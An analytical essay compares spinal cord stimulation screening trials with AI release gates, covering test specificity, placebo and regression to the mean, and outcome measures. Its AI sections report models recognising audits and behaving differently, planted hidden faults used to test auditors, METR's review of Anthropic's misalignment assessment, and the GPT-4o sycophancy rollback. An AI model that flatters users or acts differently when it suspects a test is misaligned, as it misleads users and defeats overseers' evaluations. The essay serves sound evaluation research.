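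Reaching the ceiling requires that every patient who fails the trial would also have done poorly with an implant, and stopping more patients does not guarantee that. *A single-center real-world review of 10 kHz high-frequency spinal cord stimulation outcomes* reports that 77 percent of patients at one US hospital passed the trial, and that 73 percent of the implanted patients with follow-up data had at least 50 percent relief. *Predictive Factors of Successful Spinal Cord Stimulation in Patients with Chronic Pain* covers 300 patients, and a similar share passed through to an implant, with 70 never proceeding. Yet only 51 percent of the patients in its analysis had a good outcome at six months. The form of stimulation may matter more than the strictness of the trial. In SENZA, a randomised study described in the TRIAL-STIM protocol by Eldabe, Gulve and colleagues (2018), 93 percent of patients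 passed with high-frequency stimulation and 88 percent with traditional stimulation. A year later, 79 and 51 percent respectively had at least 50 percent relief.

Even if a screening trial did not predict outcomes, a temporary lead would still let patients find out what stimulation feels like before they agree to live with it. In one set of interviews that Shanthanna and colleagues cite, nearly all patients valued this. *To Trial or Not to Trial Before Spinal Cord Stimulation for Chronic Neuropathic Pain* (Chadwick, McNaughton and colleagues, 2020) reports less enthusiasm among patients in TRIAL-STIM. Most of those interviewed after an implant questioned the need for two procedures, although some wondered whether a screening trial would have shown if they were among the people SCS does not help.

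The chance to try the treatment is a good reason to offer a screening trial, but a weaker reason to require one from a patient who would rather have a single operation. Eldabe and colleagues would keep screening trials but leave the choice to doctors and patients, and Wiśniewski and colleagues would reserve them for patients whose prospects are least clear.

### The patients nobody implants

The six-month table does not show how patients who failed the screening trial would have done with an implant, and a larger study of the same kind would not fix this. The two "true failures" never received a permanent stimulator. Six months later they had less than 50 percent relief without one, as expected for people whose pain had resisted every other treatment. The study design also partly guarantees the perfect sensitivity, because a patient who failed the trial could count against the test only by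 reaching 50 percent relief without the device.

When a patient passes the trial but the permanent implant doesn't work, doctors can find out because the patient comes back in pain. A patient who fails the trial gets no implant, so doctors can't tell whether it would have helped. At three months, the TRIAL-STIM team had no data on any of the patients who failed, and the calculated specificity was zero.

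In an older study comparing SCS with repeat back surgery, 19 of 24 patients passed the screening trial. Of 15 followed for two years, 9 still had good relief. If the trial was right about all five patients who failed it, its specificity is 5 out of 11, or 45 percent, well within the guideline's range. If two of the five would have done well with an implant, specificity falls to 3 out of 9, or 33 percent, and sensitivity falls from 100 to 82 percent. Eldabe and colleagues note that no pain outcomes were available for the patients who failed, so nobody can say which calculation is closer.

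Direct evidence is rare. *Successful long-term outcomes of spinal cord stimulation* (Oakley, Krames and colleagues, 2008) followed 12 patients who received an implant after failing the screening trial, in which their relief averaged 21 percent. At every later check, over 6 to 18 months, at least a third of them had more than 50 percent relief. That share is close to the 38 percent among patients who passed the trial in TRIAL-STIM.

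Twelve patients are far too few to settle the matter, and doctors may have implanted them because they had other reasons for optimism. One of the listed affiliations is Boston Scientific, a manufacturer. Eldabe and colleagues also criticise the study for measuring relief by comparing pain with the device on and off instead of before and after treatment. Still, if two of TRIAL-STIM's five failures would have responded, its likelihood ratio would drop to 0.99, and passing would not help predict who responds.

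The most convincing way to find out what passing the screening trial predicts would be to implant every patient, whatever their result, and compare those who passed with those who failed. Few ethics committees would welcome operating on patients whom the treatment did not seem to help, and the TRIAL-STIM team cites clinical reasons and funding rules for not attempting it.

Random assignment gets around this problem. In the direct group, 40 percent succeeded, which gives an estimate of the base rate that does not depend on the temporary trial. In the screening group, 89 percent passed and 38 percent of those succeeded, so about 34 percent of everyone screened succeeded. If the two groups were alike to begin with, another 5 percent or so of the screening group would have done well with an implant but failed the temporary trial. That is about half of those who failed. On this calculation, the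 sensitivity is 87 percent and the specificity 9 percent. With groups this small, the difference between 40 and 34 percent could easily be due to chance, but the method does not require implants in patients who failed, and a study with a few thousand patients could use it effectively.

### Gates for AI systems

Any test that rejects few candidates can prevent only a few failures. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI models would cause serious harm if released, and that a developer's tests stop 2 of the 100. Even if both of those were harmful, 8 of the 98 released models would still be harmful. The tests would have lowered the risk per release from 10 percent to just over 8 percent.

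However, a high pass rate is harder to interpret for AI than for SCS. A patient who fails a screening trial usually doesn't receive the permanent implant, whereas a developer whose model fails can add safeguards and test it again. Nearly every model may eventually pass, either because developers had to make real improvements to get through the gate or because the gate was worthless. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how each model did at the first attempt and what changed afterwards.

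Systems that a developer holds back leave the same gap in the evidence as patients who fail the trial. Nobody can observe what a general release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have done. A later release provides some evidence, as when OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after nine months, but by then other people have had time to prepare. If a delayed release causes little harm, the delay may have worked or may never have been necessary.

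False passes are also harder to detect in AI than in medicine, where every patient with an implant can report a pain score after six months. The harms that most worry AI developers may take years to appear and may depend on one user in many millions, so a year without a disaster is weak evidence that the model should have passed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined this problem in a real assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers among other things whether its models might be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It listed limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believed.

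Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

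That last doubt is about specificity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 95 times in 100 when the risk was low and 80 times in 100 when it was high. The likelihood ratio would be 1.19, so someone who was 90 percent sure beforehand that the risk was low would be 91 percent sure after reading the verdict. That reader could accept the conclusion, but the test would have added almost nothing to their confidence.

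The reviewers were confident largely because of what amounts to the base rate, since a model with limited abilities is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever its aims. That reassurance does not carry over to a more capable model, which has a different base rate. A run of correct "low" verdicts on weaker models would not show that the same methods work on stronger ones. Weinand's 82 percent was similarly of little use to patients in Leeds.

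Jurkovic and colleagues also describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes it harder to count how often outside reviewers disagree with a developer, because a review the developer blocked might never be counted.

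METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI systems that automate research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, the threshold assessment was a false pass, although the assessment of catastrophic risk was not. A developer that records only disasters would miss such cases, which offer much more frequent chances to learn that a gate is passing systems it should stop.

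### What developers would need to record

We can measure a claim's accuracy only if the claim could turn out to be wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. A claim such as "the risk is low" cannot be scored in a two-by-two table until someone specifies what would count as a mistake. OpenAI's forecasts of how often GPT-5.6 would break particular rules are much easier to test, because they can be compared with how often the model breaks those rules in real use.

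A developer that wanted to know how well its gate works would need to keep at least the following:

- The forecast made before each decision, with the outcome to be measured, the date for checking it, and the result that would have stopped the release.
- Every system that reached the gate, including those the developer delayed, dropped or changed, with the result of the first attempt kept separate from later ones.
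- What happened to each released system at fixed dates, including near misses, and how much of its use the developer could actually observe.
- What became of the systems it held back. Internal use, a later release or a rival's release of a similar model can all give partial evidence, provided the developer notes how the circumstances differed.
- How often the gate stopped systems that the developer had deliberately made unsafe.
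- Whether a system behaved differently when it appeared to recognise a test.

Pain doctors cannot create a patient who is certain not to respond to SCS, but AI developers can train a model to have a hidden fault, give it to testers who don't know about the fault, and see whether they find it. If the testers catch 27 of 30 such models, the estimated specificity is 90 percent for faults of that kind. Anthropic bases part of its argument on experience with adversarially designed training. A specificity estimated from planted faults may not apply to natural ones, which may be subtler or of a kind nobody thought to plant.

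A bad AI system can pass a trial by recognising that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge model found signs that Mythos treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

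For low-risk products, developers could go further and copy TRIAL-STIM. A company that tests every change to a writing assistant could let a random tenth of the changes skip the gate, release them to a small group of users, and compare the results with those of the changes that went through it. It could also release some of the changes that failed, which would reveal false failures directly. Nobody should do this with a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, so accuracy is easiest to measure for the gates where mistakes do the least harm.

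The most capable models are also few. TRIAL-STIM had 26 patients without lasting relief and still could not distinguish a specificity of 1 percent from one of 25 percent. A single developer might need many years to collect 26 models that should not have passed. Pooling records across companies would help, but only if the companies ran similar tests and defined failure the same way. Cotra notes that rivals learn about each other's methods mainly from published work, because legal and social barriers make private sharing difficult. Published records would therefore help developers as well as outsiders checking their decisions.

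## Why benefits shrink after a successful trial

Patients who pass a screening trial usually have less pain relief later than they did during the trial. *Sustainability of Pain Reduction from Trial Stimulation to Long-Term Follow-Up*, published in October 2026, measured the difference in 71 people who received implants at the Medical University of Vienna. Their pain averaged 6.84 out of 10 before treatment and 3.32 over the last three days of the trial. After a mean of 4.4 years, it was 4.90. The long-term reduction of 1.94 points was about 55 percent of the 3.52-point reduction during the trial.

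Much of that long-term figure is an estimate, because only 28 of the 71 patients returned a pain diary at follow-up. For the rest, the researchers used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values based on the patient's other data and pools the results. Surgeons had removed the device from 21 of the 71 patients, and their long-term scores are projections from earlier readings.

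After an average of 6.4 years, the 28 patients who returned a diary had kept more of their relief, 2.67 points or about 76 percent. Satisfied patients may be more willing to fill in a diary, which would make that figure too high. The imputed figure assumes that the missing patients fared like others with similar records, and nobody can check that. A reasonable guess is that between half and three quarters of the relief lasted, though with so few patients the true share could fall outside that range.

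The decline was similar in patients treated before and after 2012 (1.8 and 1.5 points), so newer equipment had not obviously solved the problem. But the study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell why the relief shrank. A better device would help if the stimulation wears off, but not if patients felt better during the trial mainly because they expected to.

### Expectation and attention

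A screening trial is an unusual week for someone with chronic pain because the treatment is new, the staff are attentive, and everyone hopes it will work. Wiśniewski and colleagues point out that these conditions can relieve pain through the body's own painkilling chemistry, regardless of the device's effect. Some patients may also overstate their relief because they know that getting the implant depends on it.

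Relief of this kind can be large enough to meet the 50 percent threshold. In *Magnitude, response, and psychological determinants of placebo effects in chronic low-back pain*, 87 people received a placebo injection. Their pain fell by an average of 54 percent at first, slightly more than after a real local anaesthetic. Seven hours later, it was only 29 percent below its starting level, which would no longer meet the threshold.

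*A meta-analysis of pain intensity changes after placebo interventions in facial pain* pooled 71 randomised studies and found that pain fell by about 30 percent on average, but the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one study. Expectation does not explain all of this improvement, because some of these patients would have felt better without any injection or pill.

### Regression to the mean

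Chronic pain rises and falls, so if researchers measure it at an unusually bad moment, the next measurement will probably be better even without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), the effect is more noticeable when measurements are less precise and when researchers follow up only people they selected based on an earlier measurement.

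Pain studies are prone to regression to the mean because people tend to seek treatment when their pain is worse than usual, and because most studies require a minimum level of pain. According to *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, the effect is larger when that minimum is higher.

Regression to the mean can explain the decline in Vienna only if the trial week was unusually good for the patients who went on to an implant. Selecting patients by a threshold makes this more likely. An unusually bad week before treatment would not be enough, because it would make the starting score too high and so exaggerate the relief at the trial and the relief years later by the same amount.

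### Selection by the threshold

As an invented example, suppose each patient's relief during the trial is the sum of a lasting part and a short-lived part. Across all candidates, lasting relief averages 30 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. Short-lived relief averages 15 percent, with a standard deviation of 15. The two are independent, and both follow a bell curve. Total relief in the trial then averages 45 percent, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25.

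In this example, patients pass the trial if they get at least 50 percent relief, and about 42 percent of them do. Those who pass average 68 percent relief during the trial but only about 45 percent afterward. Their average falls because many of them passed when their short-lived relief happened to be high that week, and that relief later disappears. The device remains equally effective, and nobody's illness gets worse.

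| Gate | Share who pass | Average relief in the trial | Average lasting relief | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| 12% | 91% | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 50% | 42% | 68% | 45% | 23 points |
| 70% | 16% | 83% | 54% | 29 points |

Without a threshold for passing the trial, relief falls by 15 points as the short-lived part wears off. Requiring 50 percent relief adds another 8 points to the drop. A stricter threshold makes the drop larger, but the patients who pass have more relief in the long term. A large drop after the trial is therefore not evidence that the threshold selects patients badly.

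The same assumptions give a forecast for an individual patient:

expected lasting relief = 30 + 0.64 × (relief in the trial − 45)

The 0.64 is 20² ÷ 25², the share of the variation in trial results that comes from lasting relief. A patient who just passes the trial, with 50 percent relief, can expect about 33 percent in the long run. To expect 50 percent in the long run, a patient would need about 76 percent during the trial. If relief usually shrinks after the trial, a 50 percent threshold is too low to predict 50 percent lasting relief.

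Selection probably explains little of the decline in Vienna, because the clinic gave implants to 155 of the 171 patients who had a trial. In the example, selection adds less than 2 points to the decline when 91 percent of patients pass the trial. The clinic also accepted patients with less than 50 percent relief if they used less medication or reported better function and quality of life. The accuracy figures in the Vienna study imply that about 25 of the 71 patients had 39 percent relief or less. Selection could matter more in the American data, where a much smaller share of trials led to an implant.

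### Stimulation against placebo

Some newer forms of stimulation produce no sensation, so patients cannot easily tell whether the device is on. Hara, Andresen and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Spinal Cord Burst Stimulation vs Placebo Stimulation on Disability*, used this to separate the effect of the stimulation from everything else that happens to a patient with an implant. They studied 50 people at a Norwegian hospital who had leg pain after back surgery. Burst stimulation delivers electrical pulses in closely spaced groups, and in this study the pulses were too weak to feel.

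Patients first spent two weeks with a temporary system that produced tingling. They could continue only if their leg pain fell by at least 2 points on the 10-point scale, a looser test than the 50 percent rule for anyone starting above 4. Of 65 people tested, 11 improved too little and 4 declined to take part. The other 50 received an implant and were due to have four three-month periods in random order, two with burst stimulation and two with a placebo, when the device delivered nothing. Only the nurse who set the devices knew which treatment each patient was getting.

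The main outcome was the Oswestry Disability Index, which scores how much back pain limits everyday activities, from 0 (no disability) to 100. The researchers took 10 points as the smallest change that matters to patients. From a starting average of 44.7, disability fell by 10.6 points with burst stimulation and by 9.3 points with placebo. The 1.3-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the 95 percent confidence interval makes an advantage of more than 3.9 points unlikely. Patients correctly guessed their treatment 58 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

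To enter the study, every patient's leg pain had to improve by at least 2 points during a test of tingling stimulation. Over the following year, the average improvement was 1.4 points with burst stimulation and 1.2 with placebo. The change from tingling stimulation to burst may account for some of the drop in benefit.

However, the improvement under placebo was still present when the researchers measured it at the end of three-month periods spread over a year, whereas much of the improvement after the injections vanished within hours. The researchers had no group without an implant, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from expectation rather than regression to the mean or the operation itself.

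Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has found that the apparent benefit of SCS depends heavily on what it is compared with. *What are the benefits and risks of electrical spinal cord* (2021) pooled six placebo-controlled studies of 164 people. Within the first month, pain was about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale with stimulation than with placebo, just short of the 10 points that the reviewers considered important. Other studies compared SCS plus ordinary care with ordinary care alone, and their patients knew whether they had a stimulator. In those studies, pain was 37 points lower with SCS in the first month and 31 points lower after four to eight months.

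Expectation may not explain the whole gap between 9 points and 37. The two sets of studies included different patients and devices. The placebo studies were small, and many of them switched patients between real and placebo stimulation, so relief from one period may have carried over into the next. Cochrane rated the certainty of both short-term results as very low.

Cochrane's *Spinal cord stimulation for low back pain* (2023) was more negative. It found only one placebo-controlled study with results at six months, Hara's, and none with longer follow-up. It concluded that the data did not support using SCS for low back pain outside a clinical trial. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 50 patients and one setting of one device, but the lack of longer placebo-controlled studies is a reason for caution about a treatment that people live with for years.

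### The replies to Hara

Pain specialists objected strongly. Durbhakula, Broachwala and colleagues (2023), in *Striking errors in the methodology, execution, and conclusions*, urged Cochrane to retract and revise the 2023 review, or at least publish a correction. They complained that Hara's team had tested patients with one kind of stimulation and then given them another, and that the entry test admitted people whose response was no greater than a placebo might produce. They also considered the burst setting so ineffective that the study was in effect comparing two placebos. Sherwood, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on recent spinal cord stimulation publications*, were milder, welcoming a study without industry money but arguing that its result applied only to the setting it used, since clinics normally adjust the stimulation to each patient.

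These are good reasons not to conclude from Hara's study that SCS in general does nothing. But if the burst setting was ineffective, patients' disability fell by about 10 points without effective stimulation, which makes it harder to credit the device with similar improvements in studies that have no placebo group. The criticism of the entry test is also fair, but given the injection results, a 50 percent threshold would not have excluded everyone who responds to placebo.

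Both sides have competing interests. Eldabe and Duarte, who led TRIAL-STIM, were among Hara's critics in *Issues in design, conduct, and conclusions* (2023), which lists the stimulator manufacturer Saluda Medical among its authors' affiliations. Durbhakula and colleagues point out that the Cochrane reviewers declared interests that included royalties from a book called *Surgery, the Ultimate Placebo*.

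### Whether the treatment itself wears off

Relief would also shrink if the stimulation gradually stopped working or the underlying disease got worse. The Vienna study cites earlier research in which patients with complex regional pain syndrome had either SCS with physiotherapy or physiotherapy alone. The SCS group had a clear advantage after two years but not after three or five. Regression to the mean should affect both groups alike, so it is unlikely to explain this change. Fading expectation and a real loss of effect could each explain it. Some benefit may have remained, since at five years pain had fallen by 2.5 points out of 10 with an implant and by 1.0 without one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

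The best evidence for lasting relief comes from Evoke, a study of Saluda's own device. Mekhail, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *ECAP-controlled closed-loop versus open-loop SCS for the treatment of chronic pain*, randomly assigned 134 people to open-loop or closed-loop stimulation from the same implant. Open-loop stimulation sends pulses of fixed strength, while closed-loop stimulation measures how the nerves respond to each pulse and adjusts the output to keep that response steady. All patients needed at least 50 percent relief in a temporary trial before implantation, and neither they nor the staff who assessed them knew which type of stimulation they received.

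After three years in the Evoke trial, 77.6 percent of the closed-loop group had at least 50 percent relief, against 49.3 percent of the open-loop group. If the blinding held, patients in the two groups had about the same expectations, so the gap is good evidence that how a device stimulates affects lasting relief. *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Spinal Cord Stimulation* cites the Evoke results as a reason to doubt that patients lose relief because their bodies get used to the treatment.

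Evoke did not have a placebo group, so nobody knows how many of its responders would have improved without stimulation. More than a third of the patients did not complete the three-year follow-up. The researchers generally carried forward missing patients' last scores, which would hide a later decline. Saluda funded the study and employed several of its authors. Even so, Evoke and Hara are compatible, because stimulation that adjusts to the patient may produce lasting relief even if a fixed setting too weak to feel adds almost nothing to placebo.

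### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, after the new version did well in tests and pleased the first people to try it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

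OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it ran before launching an update. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. A/B tests, in which a small random share of users gets the new version while the others keep the old one, seemed to show that people liked the update. Some expert testers who tried it by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the launch process had no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update.

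The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

One likely cause was a reward that OpenAI had added to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also used thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up would tend to do well on them whether or not it gave better advice.

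OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A week of pain scores has a similar problem. Someone who has just received praise can rate the conversation immediately, but may need weeks to discover that the advice was bad.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch.

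### Other reasons early AI results may not last

In online experiments, people often use a new feature more simply because it is new. This novelty effect fades as they get used to it. Regular users can also dislike a change until they learn to work with it. A developer can look for both effects by comparing the old and new versions at each length of time people have had access, instead of averaging over the whole experiment.

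A company may test hundreds of small changes to a product and launch those that score above a threshold, much as a clinic selects patients after a trial. Suppose, for simplicity, that the changes' true effects and the errors in measuring them both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. On average, half of the measured gain in the launched changes would then come from measurement error. The launched changes would therefore tend to improve the product less than the gains measured in the tests, even if users never tired of them.

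Early users of an AI system also differ from later ones, whereas in SCS the same patient goes through the trial and lives with the implant. The organisations in a limited preview are often specialists with the time and skill to make a model useful. When everyone else gets access, the average benefit can fall even if every early user benefits as much as before. OpenAI's alpha phase has the same weakness, because people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably aren't typical of the 500 million who were using ChatGPT each week in 2025.

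Test awareness can also make early results look too good, and Anthropic has reported that its Claude models sometimes voice suspicion of being tested.

### A comparison group in a limited preview

Both fields can deal with several of these problems by using a concurrent comparison group, made up of otherwise similar people who go without the new treatment or product over the same period. Subtracting one group's improvement from the other's removes anything that affects both groups equally. This includes regression to the mean if researchers assign people to the groups at random, but it includes the effect of expectation only if people do not know which group they are in.

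A pain clinic could, in principle, build such a comparison into each screening trial. If the patient cannot feel the stimulation, the clinic could switch the temporary device on and off in random order and see whether the pain changes with it. But relief may continue for a while after the device goes off, so a trial of about a week allows very few switches. Hara's team could give each setting three months only because the patients already had implants.

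AI developers can more easily run a controlled comparison during a limited preview, because some applicants have to wait anyway. Suppose 40 security teams qualify for a preview with room for 20. The developer draws lots to choose which 20 get the new model. The other 20 keep the previous model but receive the same briefings and technical support. For six weeks, every team counts the confirmed software flaws it repairs.

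Suppose repairs rise by 40 percent among teams with the new model and by 25 percent among teams still waiting for it, perhaps because taking part in the trial led managers to assign more staff to the work. The model's effect is the difference, 15 percentage points, but a developer without a comparison group would have reported 40 percent.

Some details would make the result more reliable:

- Where possible, the developer should send individual tasks at random to the old or the new model without telling the user which. It could then ask users to guess, as Hara's team did, to see whether they had worked it out.
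- If the developer uses the first three weeks to decide whether to go ahead, it should estimate the size of the benefit from the last three. Otherwise a lucky start counts both as the reason for the decision and as evidence that it was right.
- The draw should include some ordinary organisations that had to be persuaded to join. Random assignment among enthusiasts gives a fair estimate only for enthusiasts.
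- To deal with test awareness, the developer needs to compare the same model in tests and in real use. Giving an older model the same tests would not help, since it might recognise them too.

Sending individual tasks to different models also increases the sample size. If about half the teams in each group of 20 reach some target, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 31 percentage points, so only a very large benefit would be detectable. With 2,000 tasks for each model, the margin falls to about 3 points, though the real margin would be wider because tasks from the same team resemble one another.

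One objection to a lottery is that it keeps a useful defensive tool from teams that need it. While there is room for only 20 teams, the lottery does little harm, since another 20 would have to wait under any selection method. The objection becomes much stronger once the developer could safely serve everyone. Many teams also rely on the same software, which complicates the comparison. If a team with the new model repairs a shared program, the waiting teams have one fewer flaw to find, so a simple count of repairs would exaggerate the new model's advantage.

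The A/B tests gave the GPT-4o update a comparison group, but the update still went wrong. A comparison is only as good as the outcome it measures, and flattery raised the ratings. OpenAI might have learned more by asking users some weeks later whether the advice had turned out well. Most developers won't wait that long before a launch, but they can continue the comparison afterwards.

For example, a developer could keep a random 1 percent of consenting users on the older model for three months after general release. Suppose the new model's advantage in the share of tasks completed falls from 15 percentage points in the first week to 5 in the twelfth. The developer would then have good reason to think most of the early advantage was temporary. Without the comparison group, a falling success rate might only mean that users had started giving the new model harder work.

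## Measuring one outcome or many

A comparison group can show how much of an improvement comes from a new treatment or product, but someone still has to choose which improvement to count. In TRIAL-STIM, that choice moves the success rate from about a third of patients to nearly all of them. Eldabe and colleagues used several measures, with these results at six months:

| Measure | Screening group | Direct group |
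|---|---|---|
| At least 50% pain relief | 15 of 41 (37%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| At least 30% pain relief | 23 of 41 (56%) | 28 of 48 (58%) |
| Overall improvement, in the patient's own judgement | 38 of 39 (97%) | 41 of 47 (87%) |
| Average disability (0 is none, 100 the worst) | 36.2, from 56.1 | 41.4, from 57.6 |
| Average quality of life (1 is full health) | 0.57, from 0.32 | 0.53, from 0.30 |

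Eighteen of the 41 patients in the screening group had less than 30 percent pain relief. Yet only one of the 39 who answered the question about overall improvement reported no improvement, so at least 15 of those 18 must have felt better overall.

The pain score may have missed real benefits, such as better sleep or patients being able to stand for longer. But a question about overall improvement is probably easy to answer favorably, and nearly all these patients knew they had an implant. In Hara's study, disability fell by 9 points while the device delivered no stimulation. The 97 percent figure is better evidence that patients were glad of the treatment than that the stimulation worked.

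The choice of measure also affects how well the screening trial seems to predict success. Of the patients who passed the trial, 38 percent succeeded by the 50 percent standard. By the 30 percent standard, the figure would be between 54 and 59 percent, depending on how the two patients who failed the trial fared. But 56 percent of the whole group reached 30 percent relief, so a pass still gave almost no information about who would succeed. Choosing an easier definition of success can improve any gate's record in this way.

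### Where the cut-offs come from

The usual standards come from IMMPACT, the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials. *Interpreting the clinical importance of treatment outcomes in chronic pain clinical trials* (2008) reports on a meeting where 40 people from universities, government, the drug industry and a patients' organisation proposed provisional benchmarks. *Interpreting the clinical importance of group differences in chronic pain clinical trials* (Dworkin, Turk and colleagues, 2009) summarises the benchmarks for pain. A fall in pain of one point out of 10, or 10 to 20 percent, is a minimal improvement. A fall of two points or 30 percent is "moderately important", and 50 percent is "substantial".

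The two-point and 30 percent standards are based on patients' judgements. *Clinical importance of changes in chronic pain intensity* compared each patient's change in pain score with the patient's overall assessment at the end, using ten placebo-controlled studies of pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain, across five painful conditions. A fall of about two points, or 30 percent, separated patients who felt "much improved" or better from the rest. Patients who started with worse pain needed a larger drop in points to feel that much better, but about the same percentage drop. This is a good argument for setting the SCS rule as a percentage.

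The argument for setting the proportion at 50 percent is weaker. SCS researchers were already using that figure when IMMPACT labelled it "substantial", so the rule cannot have come from the label. A patient with 40 percent relief fails the screening trial, although patients in the drug studies with that much relief tended to call themselves much improved.

There are still reasons to ask for more than 30 percent. None of the patients in those studies was deciding whether to have an operation, and people may reasonably want more relief from surgery than from a capsule. Relief also tends to shrink after the trial. In the previous section's invented example, a patient with 50 percent relief during the trial could expect about 33 percent in the long run, still just above the moderately important level.

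Dworkin and colleagues warn against using these standards to judge the difference between two groups. One patient's improvement includes the effects of expectation and regression to the mean, which largely cancel out when researchers compare groups. In eight studies of pain from diabetic nerve damage, two widely used drugs reduced pain by only 0.9 to 1.5 points more than placebo. A drug with an advantage well below two points can still help a fair number of people. In one of their hypothetical examples, a one-point advantage raises the share of patients who improve by at least two points from 27 to 42 percent.

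TRIAL-STIM's two-point standard for comparing its groups was therefore probably too demanding. The study could not rule out a difference of 1.2 points, which is about the size of the benefit from those drugs.

AI developers could make the same mistake. A target of "20 percent more tasks completed" is much easier to meet if measured against last month than against similar users who kept the old model.

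### What a cut-off discards

Suppose two patients start with an average pain score of 8. One gets 49 percent relief and fails, while the other gets 51 percent and passes, even though their final scores differ by 0.16 points, far less than anyone could reliably feel. A third patient with 95 percent relief passes just as the second did. Dworkin and colleagues make this objection with 29 and 31 percent, and add that dividing patients into responders and non-responders discards useful information and makes real effects harder to detect. If an outcome follows a bell curve and researchers split it in the middle, they need about 57 percent more patients to detect the same small effect.

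A clinic must decide whether or not to implant a stimulator, so it needs a cut-off. But it can keep the actual scores and treat a result near the cut-off as uncertain. Researchers can also report the share of patients who reach each possible cut-off. In the screening group in TRIAL-STIM, 56 percent of patients had at least 30 percent relief and 37 percent had at least 50 percent relief. Reporting every cut-off would also give the figure for readers who think 40 percent is the right standard.

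### Why one outcome is defensible in spinal cord stimulation

Patients try SCS to relieve pain, and only they can say how much pain they have. They also have the surgery and live with the device, so they bear most of the risk. If a patient thinks a modest improvement is worth a scar and a small chance of infection, a doctor has little basis for overruling them, though whoever pays for the device may disagree.

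Pain relief should also improve other things, such as sleep and activity, and when it does, the pain score partly reflects those benefits. Using a single main outcome also makes lucky successes less likely. A clinic that checks many outcomes and counts any good result as a success will find more successes by chance.

The argument is weaker when a patient's pain and the rest of their life don't improve together. A patient may report half the pain but still be unable to work. For research on chronic pain, IMMPACT recommends measuring physical and emotional functioning and patients' overall ratings as well as pain. *Core Outcome Sets and Multidimensional Assessment Tools for Harmonizing Outcome Measure* gives two more items from IMMPACT's list: adverse events, and whether participants stuck with the treatment or left the study early.

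In their guideline, Shanthanna and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge a screening trial on pain relief, function, painkiller use and overall satisfaction. They give this recommendation a lower grade than the requirement for 50 percent pain relief. Patients may not be able to cut their medication within a week, so the guideline accepts stable use and treats an increase as a sign of failure. To assess function, it suggests choosing an activity that matters to the patient and that they could realistically manage during the trial. When the guideline appeared, no one had used a composite score to judge screening trials.

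Published research has moved in the same direction. Wiśniewski, Szczupak and colleagues (2026), in *From Pain Relief to Multidimensional Outcomes*, classified 3,687 publications on SCS by the outcomes they mention. Pain relief appears in 96 percent of them. The share that mention function, quality of life or sleep rose from 57 percent in the 1990s to 78 percent in the 2020s, and longer abstracts explain only part of the rise. But these figures describe what researchers write about, and a clinic that measures sleep carefully can still base its decision on the pain score alone.

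### Benefit measures for a general-purpose AI system

A general-purpose AI system has no equivalent of the patient's main complaint. One person uses it to fix software and another to plan lessons, so a developer setting a benefit threshold has to choose among imperfect measures.

**Completed tasks** are easy to count and close to what many customers pay for, but the count leaves out the time spent checking and fixing the results. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that take half an hour each by hand, or 50 hours in total. A model gets 90 of them right. The team spends 15 minutes checking each result and an hour fixing each of the ten failures, which comes to 35 hours. The model completes 90 percent of the tasks but saves only 30 percent of the time. If each check took 25 minutes, using the model would take longer than doing the tasks by hand. The count also includes tasks that nobody should have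 done, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email.

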